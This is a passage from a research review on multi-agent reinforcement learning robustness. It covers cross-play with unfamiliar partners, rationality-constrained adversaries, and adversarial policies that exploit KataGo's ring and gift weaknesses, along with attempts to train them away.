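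The method fails when a good solution requires partners to be reliable. In another example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send one of two free signals, but the pair would need a private convention to give them meaning. She can also show Bob the animal, which deducts points from their score, or quit, which earns 1 point. If the deduction is 3, the pair can earn 7 without a convention, and high-entropy training finds this solution. If the deduction is 8, the pair can still earn 2, which is better than quitting. But Bob acts so randomly during training that he often guesses wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice learns to quit. This is relative overgeneralisation again, caused here by the high entropy that was meant to prevent private conventions. In the card game Yokai, the gap between self-play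 and cross-play closed only at entropy weights so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

The cross-play scores in these studies mostly come from a single team's code, but a real stranger would have different code as well as a different seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters by writing 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, with different network designs and training settings. They discarded the 11 that did badly in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, so the choice of code made no meaningful difference. The same team wrote all the versions, and the experiment covers only one game and one method. It also doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

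### Independent learners that coped with a stranger

LeRoy and Kolb report in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) that independent PPO agents cooperated well with an unfamiliar partner even without special measures. In their simulated task, two drones chase moving targets while two observers help find the targets. The agents averaged a reward of 125.06 with their training partners and 129.38 when LeRoy and Kolb replaced one agent per episode with one trained by a different algorithm. Agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners scored 174.52 in the same replacement test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

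This is weak evidence that the agents had learned to cooperate with strangers in general. The standard deviations were 141.62 and 153.70, larger than the averages, so a moderate loss could easily have gone unnoticed. The task may also need few conventions. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones see it automatically, so they don't have to exchange signals. The result may therefore resemble the apple-collecting game more than Hanabi.

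Independent learning cannot by itself prevent habits that work only with an agent's training partners, though LeRoy and Kolb suggest that it does because those partners keep changing as they learn. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents learned independently and lost up to 71.7% of their reward with agents they had not trained with. Independent PPO with a low entropy bonus scored only 0.31 in four-player Hanabi cross-play.

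### A language model trained against one opponent

Training against a fixed opponent carries the same risk in a stronger form, because the opponent never adapts. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compared this with self-play for a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained separate copies of the model on noughts and crosses and on Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker, either by self-play or against a fixed expert opponent. They then tested each copy on six games. The scores are normalised so that higher is better, and pairs of numbers give the results when moving first and second:

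| Game in the test | Trained on noughts and crosses, self-play | Trained on noughts and crosses, fixed opponent | Trained on Kuhn poker, self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker, fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 75.30 / 32.10 | 88.00 / 41.95 | 69.85 / 25.50 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.15 / 3.42 | 63.15 / 28.84 | 79.04 / 22.49 | 76.19 / 15.64 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.48 | 34.93 | 44.98 | 0.00 |
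| Connect Four | 30.65 / 14.85 | 20.35 / 5.65 | 27.60 / 12.70 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Leduc poker | 58.36 / 27.65 | 47.38 / 35.55 | 63.94 / 62.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.75 | 12.22 | 29.35 | 0.00 |

The copy that practised noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent did better at that game than the self-play copy, but worse at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. In the two poker games, it did worse when moving first and better when moving second. Yuan and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent leads to overfitting.

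The table measures only how well the training carries over to other games, not how well the model handles an unfamiliar opponent in the same game. The competitive tests used strong fixed opponents, which may have favoured the copy that trained against one. The Kuhn poker copy scored zero in all five other games, including a larger form of poker. That looks more like a general breakdown of the model than tactics that suit only one opponent.

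### Adversaries that could still be good partners

In competitive games, one can look for a policy's weaknesses by rewarding an opponent for exposing them. In cooperative games, self-play discourages this search because each agent loses reward when it exposes its partner's weakness. Rewarding one partner for lowering the other's score usually produces sabotage, in which the adversary does not do its share of the task and no change to the other agent's policy can help.

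Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate this with a small game. The victim, the agent under attack, chooses the row, the adversary chooses the column, and both receive the same reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always chooses E. The victim gets −1 with either action, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have. If $U$ is the victim's reward, $\pi_v$ the victim's policy and $\pi_a$ the adversary's, the adversary solves

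$$\min_{\pi_a} U(\pi_v,\pi_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_a\in BR(\pi')\ \text{for some partner policy }\pi'.$$

C is a best response to a partner that plays A, and D is a best response to one that plays B. E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. If the victim plays A with probability $x$, it now gets $x$ against C and $1-x$ against D. The adversary picks whichever gives the victim less, so the victim does best with $x=1/2$, which guarantees it 0.5. A pair that had agreed on A and C would get 1.

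In a large game, nobody can check directly whether a policy is a best response to something, so Rational Policy Gradient gives the adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that teach the adversary habits that lower the victim's reward. The training algorithm works out how a small change in the manipulator's policy would alter the adversary's next learning step, and how that step would affect the victim's reward. In a small share of its training games, the adversary plays as the victim's cooperative partner, so that the victim's behaviour is not completely unfamiliar to it. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

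In one small Overcooked kitchen, this method found a partner that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 without sabotage. The self-play agent had learned to pass its partner clockwise, and the new partner had learned to go anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move out of the way. Either direction is reasonable, and many people might choose anticlockwise.

Low cross-play scores can come from agents obstructing unfamiliar partners rather than from a large difference in strategy. Adversarial diversity trains several pairs to score well within each pair and badly across pairs, in order to produce agents with different conventions. In the same kitchen, its agents scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, because agents that met a stranger stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked it. With the same rationality constraint, both scores were 240. An agent can learn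 to pass on either side without losing anything, so good play in this kitchen does not require incompatible conventions, even though ordinary self-play produced one.

Earlier attempts to prevent sabotage made it hard for agents to tell whether they were playing with their own partner or a stranger. Lauffer and colleagues show why this can fail with a game that has only one situation:

| | C | D | E |
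|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The pairs (A, C) and (B, E) each score 1, but they score 0 if they swap partners. If the first pair replaces C with D, its own score falls only to 0.9, but D paired with B scores −1. With the cross-play weight that Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, this change raises the diversity objective from 2 to 2.15. D is worse than C whatever the partner does, so it is never a best response, and the rationality constraint excludes it.

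CoMeDi, one of the earlier methods, scored 220 in self-play but 2 in cross-play in the small kitchen, again because of sabotage. However, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi with 25 people in a different kitchen, where it scored higher on average than an expert human partner did.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how well different agents withstand attack, in a game where two agents collect red or green coins and score when they match colours. One attack looks for a rational partner that minimises the victim's reward. A second looks for a rational partner with whom the victim does badly but another agent does well, so the shortfall is clearly the victim's. They call this shortfall regret:

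| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Under the reward attack | Under the regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with the constraint | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that maximises regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent would have seemed as good as any other if tested with the reward attack alone. The regret attack revealed weaknesses in it and in the agents trained with adversarial diversity, even though the latter had cooperated well with many unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. Training against a regret-maximising adversary gave the best protection and reduced training reward by only 0.05.

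The method needs a lot of compute and has so far run only on small games, including versions of Hanabi with three or four colours. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as self-play, and adding the manipulators slows training by about a further factor of three. The gradients are noisy, so training needs large batches. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training always ends with a rational adversary.

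## What happens when an opponent is trained to find the weakness?

Lauffer and colleagues had to restrict their adversary because an adversary in a cooperative game can always do damage through sabotage. A zero-sum game needs no such restriction, because an opponent is supposed to make the other side lose. Anyone who can play repeatedly against a fixed agent can therefore train a new policy, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it. This policy makes only moves that the rules allow.

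Because the victim does not learn during the attack, training the adversary is an ordinary single-agent problem. Unless training finds an exact best response, the adversary's results give only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

### Humanoids that lost to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty kickers that Bansal and colleagues had trained. These agents had played against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, and they could beat a range of opponents. The adversaries could observe the victim's actions but could not see inside its network. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, and received a reward only at the end of each game.

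In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A blocker from the original training stopped the runner 47% of the time, while the adversary stopped it 86% of the time. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blockers then won this often:

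| | Runner that sees the blocker | Runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it does far better against the adversary when it cannot see its opponent. The adversary must therefore have been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. More information would never make an ideal reasoner do worse, but nothing guarantees this for a trained network.

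Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all produced activity inside the victim's network that was almost as unusual as the activity the adversary produced, yet they won less than 1% of games in running and sumo. The penalty shoot-out is weaker evidence because these simple opponents won 30% to 50% of games there.

The attack also worked less well in sumo, where a wrestler that lies down loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when they observe more of the adversary's body. Victims observed 24 numbers describing a humanoid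 adversary's body and 15 describing a four-legged one. However, a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of observation.

Gleave and colleagues expect such attacks to work even when neither player could improve by making a small change to its policy. The adversary starts from a random policy, so it can find a way of playing very different from anything the victim's training partners tried. But these victims played clumsily and could not look ahead, and it was unclear whether a much stronger agent would have similar weaknesses.

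### Training an adversary for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they could not inspect the network's weights.

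The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about 1/48 as much computation per position.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the tree search, because the usual version would model KataGo as playing the way the adversary does. On each pass down the tree, the modified search chooses the adversary's moves by the usual AlphaZero score, but samples KataGo's moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. The averages and counts in the score include only positions where it is the adversary's turn or the game is over.

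This predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. That predicts its moves better but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they did not use it for training.

An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so this one started against early saved versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. It also learned to predict extra details, such as which player would end up owning each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

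### Passing too early

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the board wins.

At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. Computer rules mostly count the board as it stands, so an empty area belongs to a player only if no opposing stones border it. KataGo's rules make an exception for stones inside territory that is completely secure.

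The first adversary exploited this difference. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed as if it had already won. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner counted as territory, but the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's larger area from counting.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which Wang and colleagues place at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's final move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

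This loss is hard to dismiss as a technicality, even though KataGo would have won under human scoring. Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make KataGo pass as people do. KataGo had also trained under these rules, which its developer estimates covered between a few per cent and 20% of its training games.

The weakness was easy to remove, however. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, this adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search accurately. With 32 visits, KataGo was safe. Simple scripts could also exploit the same network when it played without search, and one that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the trained adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

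### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against KataGo with the new rule. They started again from an early version. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 visits per move. The new adversary found a different weakness, which did not depend on passing or scoring.

The adversary first builds a small group that looks hopeless. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

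In a typical game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that someone with only a few months' experience might have found.

The adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule, even when KataGo searched for a very long time:

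| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The adversary's win rate against KataGo at ten million visits is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range is above 50 percent.

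If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits averages 0.946 per game. Perfect players who take each colour equally often would average 0 against each other, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is about as exploitable, although KataGo beats nearly every other opponent.

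The attack took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or about 2,220 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. An earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of games against KataGo with the added rule and 4,096 visits. This was enough computing to train a strong general player, since the original KataGo had beaten two other leading programs after only 513 such days. The evidence that the adversary didn't win by being better at Go therefore comes from its games against people, not from the amount of computing it used.

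### What KataGo's network gets wrong

For most of a losing game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the capture. The adversary's own estimates are less extreme and change more slowly.

More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it. The team's expert chose ten positions in which KataGo, searching 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that KataGo had to see further ahead to avoid. In 25 games won by an earlier adversary, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo searching ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each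 of five positions that it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move every time. A search that stops before the capture still relies on the network's evaluation, which misjudges the ring.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, hypothesises that the weakness arises because the network may count a ring's liberties repeatedly and so treat the group as very safe. The network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so information about the liberties may travel all the way round the ring. The network may then count the same liberties again if it cannot detect that the information has returned to its starting point. Such rings are also rare in normal play.

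Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best move or the safety of any group. KataGo often evaluated the two positions very differently. At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when this network was compared with a later one trained on ring positions. These channels did not stand out in pairs where the ring was broken in both positions.

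This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the mistake. The retrained network already differed noticeably from the old one around layer 21, so the problem may start earlier. Altering the channels directly would be a stronger test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a repair could target them.

### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of its real opponent's.

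The method transferred much better when humans used it. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network or an exact sequence of moves.

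*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the attack, concludes from such games that the strongest programs are not really superhuman. Whether that is right depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo plays far better than any person in normal games, but not in every kind of position, and an opponent can steer the game towards positions where it is weak.

Around the same time, another team trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. One commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* suspects that this attacker found something like the early-pass weakness. If so, separately trained programs share that weakness too.

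### Is strong play nearly transitive?

The adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about beginner level. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that in the novice's games the adversary was predicting KataGo's moves rather than a person's. A better model of its opponents might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, because the adversary did not even transfer well between versions of KataGo.

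KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes Go as a game considered mostly transitive. Yet these four players fit the paper's definition of a fully cyclic game, in which all the players can form one ring where each beats the next.

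Results from four selected players do not show that Go is a cyclic game, and results among people may still be close to transitive. *JiangJun* (2023) studied human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found that cycles were most common at middle ratings and rarer towards the top and bottom. Sanjaya and colleagues had found the same pattern in chess. But samples of rated players are unlikely to include a policy like the adversary's.

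The result is a serious problem for the strict, layered version of the spinning-top hypothesis, because novices and KataGo would have to be in the same layer. A layer that wide would be almost useless for measuring strength.

The looser version still holds, but its measure of width depends heavily on which players are in the sample. Suppose that professionals beat the adversary, as novices do, and that every result is certain. Without the adversary, KataGo beats everyone and forms the top Nash cluster alone. Adding the adversary triples the width of the top cluster, because KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the equilibrium mixture contains all three in equal parts. The novice beats the adversary but loses to the other two, which earns $-1/3$ on average against this mixture, so the novice is excluded from the top cluster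 even though the beginner-level adversary is included.

The Go samples that supported the hypothesis came from tiny boards, so they could not have revealed this weakness. The ring adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger, where it had room to build the ring.

Czarnecki and colleagues foresaw part of the problem. They warned that an algorithm that trains policies to beat certain agents may find very weak policies that do so, and that cycles may therefore be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. Their hypothesis could also be defended on the grounds that KataGo is not near the top. Perfect play cannot lose on average, so exploitable cycles must eventually disappear as play improves. But this defence implies that a record of beating professionals cannot show how close a program is to the top.

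Training can remove protection that a weaker player had by accident. As the adversary improved against KataGo's later networks, it won less often against a much earlier one. The team's expert thinks the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its group without the network detecting the trap.

### Attacks outside Go

Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and call for researchers to try similar attacks in other games. Recent work adds some evidence, but most of it concerns weaker agents or different kinds of attack.

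The most direct evidence comes from a thesis, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), which froze policies from several training methods and trained an exploiter against each in a two-player game. The exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every method. Against independent PPO, they won 96% of games when playing one side and 91% when playing the other. The thesis concludes that none of the methods had come close to an equilibrium.

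Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a bystander on neither side can act as an adversary. They trained bystanders in small StarCraft II battles and driving simulations. The bystanders could not see the victims' rewards, so they learned from estimates of how much they damaged or delayed the victims. On four StarCraft maps, the bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96%. The cut was 80% on a simulated motorway and 40% at a junction.

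These results are harder to interpret than KataGo's losses because a car that delays another may only be blocking the road, which no policy could prevent. Gleave and colleagues had limited their own study to zero-sum games because in other settings, such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable.

A still stronger attacker can change the game itself. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested adversaries that remove some of an agent's legal actions, in poker and other games. In one family of poker games, removing strategically chosen actions did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. The attacked agents did not recover with further training. This suggests that self-play agents can depend heavily on a few important actions, although a normal opponent cannot remove them.

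Researchers can also search for difficult situations without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this for any type of agent and collects a varied set of failures. Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand in Go. Black can always win by answering each threat in an obvious way, yet when KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Searching this way takes less computation than training an adversary, but the victim might never let the position arise in a real game. The ring attack is stronger evidence of a practical weakness, because the adversary had to reach every winning position through legal play from an ordinary start.

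## Can a known weakness be trained away?

Some weaknesses can be trained away. KataGo's developers corrected its poor play in the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening, by adding positions from it to the training games. An added rule stopped KataGo from passing too early. The ring weakness has been much harder to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: practising ring positions, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of neural network.

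They regarded Go as a favourable case because KataGo is far stronger than any person, an adversary can only make legal moves, and playing well and playing safely do not fundamentally conflict in a zero-sum game. The right defence is also easy to teach to a beginner, who only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

The attacks followed Wang and colleagues' method, except that most of the new adversaries started from an existing one instead of from random weights.

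### Practising ring positions

The first defence was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, which its developer began doing in December 2022. The share of these games grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found further examples. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the network of May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search. But after further training, the adversary moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side, and won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

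Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much of this practice. They report that retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, but they give no search setting for that figure. The rates they report with a search setting are lower, at 65% with 4,096 visits and 27% with 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that the practice had left it fewer ways to win.

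In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which drew KataGo into larger, longer rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The larger ring also worked against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. That was more than the adversary trained against that network had won. The weakness therefore existed before the latest round of training, and the earlier adversary had not found it.

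People can use these attacks too. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, used a large ring to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrower attack at 512 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They started one adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it discovered the ring attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they estimate the network becomes superhuman.

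In Go, a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Most rule sets also have a superko rule, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board.

The adversary sets up a place where KataGo lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, which saves a group that was effectively dead. Even without the superko rule, KataGo would gain nothing by giving up the two stones.

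*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. A similar offer at move 344 revived a large group, and another at move 366 turned the game in the adversary's favour.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer said his best guess was that the network has overgeneralised from the many cases in which the shape is harmless. He said the shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the stones were played in a different order. He also said that the superko rule almost never affects which move is best, and that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the rule is changed.

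Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, search corrects it more easily than the ring mistake. The gift adversary's win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo played without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Training also helped. After the developer added gift positions to the training games, this adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues do not report retraining the adversary, so we can't tell from these games whether a variant would still work.

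### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers occasionally added ring positions to its training by hand. Tseng and colleagues' second defence automated this training and made it much more intensive. It began with the original adversary and the 2022 version of KataGo, which had never trained on ring positions. In each round, KataGo trained first, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new KataGo.

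With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary played badly in every other respect. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because games from every round stayed in its training data. The training also made it slightly weaker overall, and it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 version when both used 4,096 visits.

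However, a ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the others, it used a ring. From round to round, the attacks differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was sometimes very large and sometimes tiny. In the last round it was a small diamond that KataGo surrounded with a square. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn to beat them more or less one by one.

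The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth adversary also beat the KataGo versions from those rounds, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local optima, so their failure was weak evidence that KataGo was safe.

The ninth adversary descended from eight adversaries trained on successive versions of KataGo, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more that played only against the final version. One started from the early version that had not yet discovered rings, and it still discovered them. In its games, KataGo's stones form a ring with joints that are normally unbreakable, because KataGo can answer a cut on either side. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one joint. KataGo should capture one of the many stones the adversary has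 left exposed. Instead it repairs the joint, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which started from the original ring adversary and passes for its first few moves, won 91% and 5%. The adversaries' own search of 600 visits a move does not explain their success at 512, because the passing adversary still won 91% when it used only 64 visits.

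The 4% and 5% win rates suggest that nine rounds gave real protection from outside adversaries, since the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary's 42% win rate shows that a serious weakness remained even at 65,536 visits. The same adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never met in training, so the weakness was not limited to this defence.

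The two new adversaries may simply have needed more training. Progress in such runs is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. But both new adversaries had stopped improving when their runs ended, and nobody knows whether more training would have helped.

### Replacing the convolutional network

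All the Go programs that had lost to the ring attack probably used convolutional networks, in which information moves only between neighbouring points. This fitted David Wu's hypothesis that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once. Tseng and colleagues tested whether such networks caused the weakness by training a program with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The program learned only from self-play, so it could not learn the mistake from a convolutional network.

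The new program was weaker than KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues put it at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above them with 65,536. According to *Vision transformer*, also on the project's website, it beat the professional Yilun Yang, then lost one game and won one against another professional, Ryan Li. Li won with the Flying Dagger opening. The program had not trained on the extra positions that KataGo's developers had added for that opening, and it seems to have developed the same weakness as early versions of KataGo.

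The ring weakness also reappeared in the transformer. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The program failed on small rings too, so the problem is probably not just that a 16-layer transformer is too shallow to judge large ones. On an 11×11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly dropped to 1.7%. More search also corrected the estimate for the original position, which fell to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

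They also trained a small convolutional program in the same way as the transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer easily beat the convolutional program, so the attack did not depend on the type of network. Both programs became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly safer.

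*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers defended somewhat better against the ring adversary than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid still misjudged some ring positions. The type of network therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is, but convolution is not its cause.

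### What causes the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that a program that plays only against itself may settle into a local equilibrium, where its method of judging whether groups are safe works in every game it plays but fails badly on rings.

KataGo's developer puts more weight on the number of cases. Rings vary in features such as their size, whether they contain an eye, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to rings well enough. On this view, each adversary finds one of many flaws more or less by chance, and its training does not push it to find the rest.

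The two accounts are compatible, since self-play is why rings are rare, but they suggest different remedies. If the opponents are the problem, training against more varied ones should help even if nobody adds ring positions. A large and varied enough supply of ring positions should work if the problem is the examples, regardless of who plays the games.

Tseng and colleagues leave open a third possibility, that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally. Networks may learn a rule for judging groups that fits the examples but does not extend to new kinds of ring. The nine-round defence gives this some support, because KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games against ring attackers and still lost to a new variant. But each attacker mostly repeated one shape, so those games included few kinds of ring.

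Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Train a network on millions of ring positions with known answers, leaving out whole types, such as rings without an eye. Good judgement on the missing types would mean that it had lacked varied examples. Continued failure would point to the way networks generalise.
- Keep the network and the number of games the same, but replace some of the self-play with games against varied opponents, without adding any ring positions. If a new adversary then had much more difficulty, the choice of opponents would be at least partly responsible.
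- Train much deeper transformers on the same games as shallow ones. Tseng and colleagues doubt that slightly more depth would help, but do not rule out that a much deeper network would.

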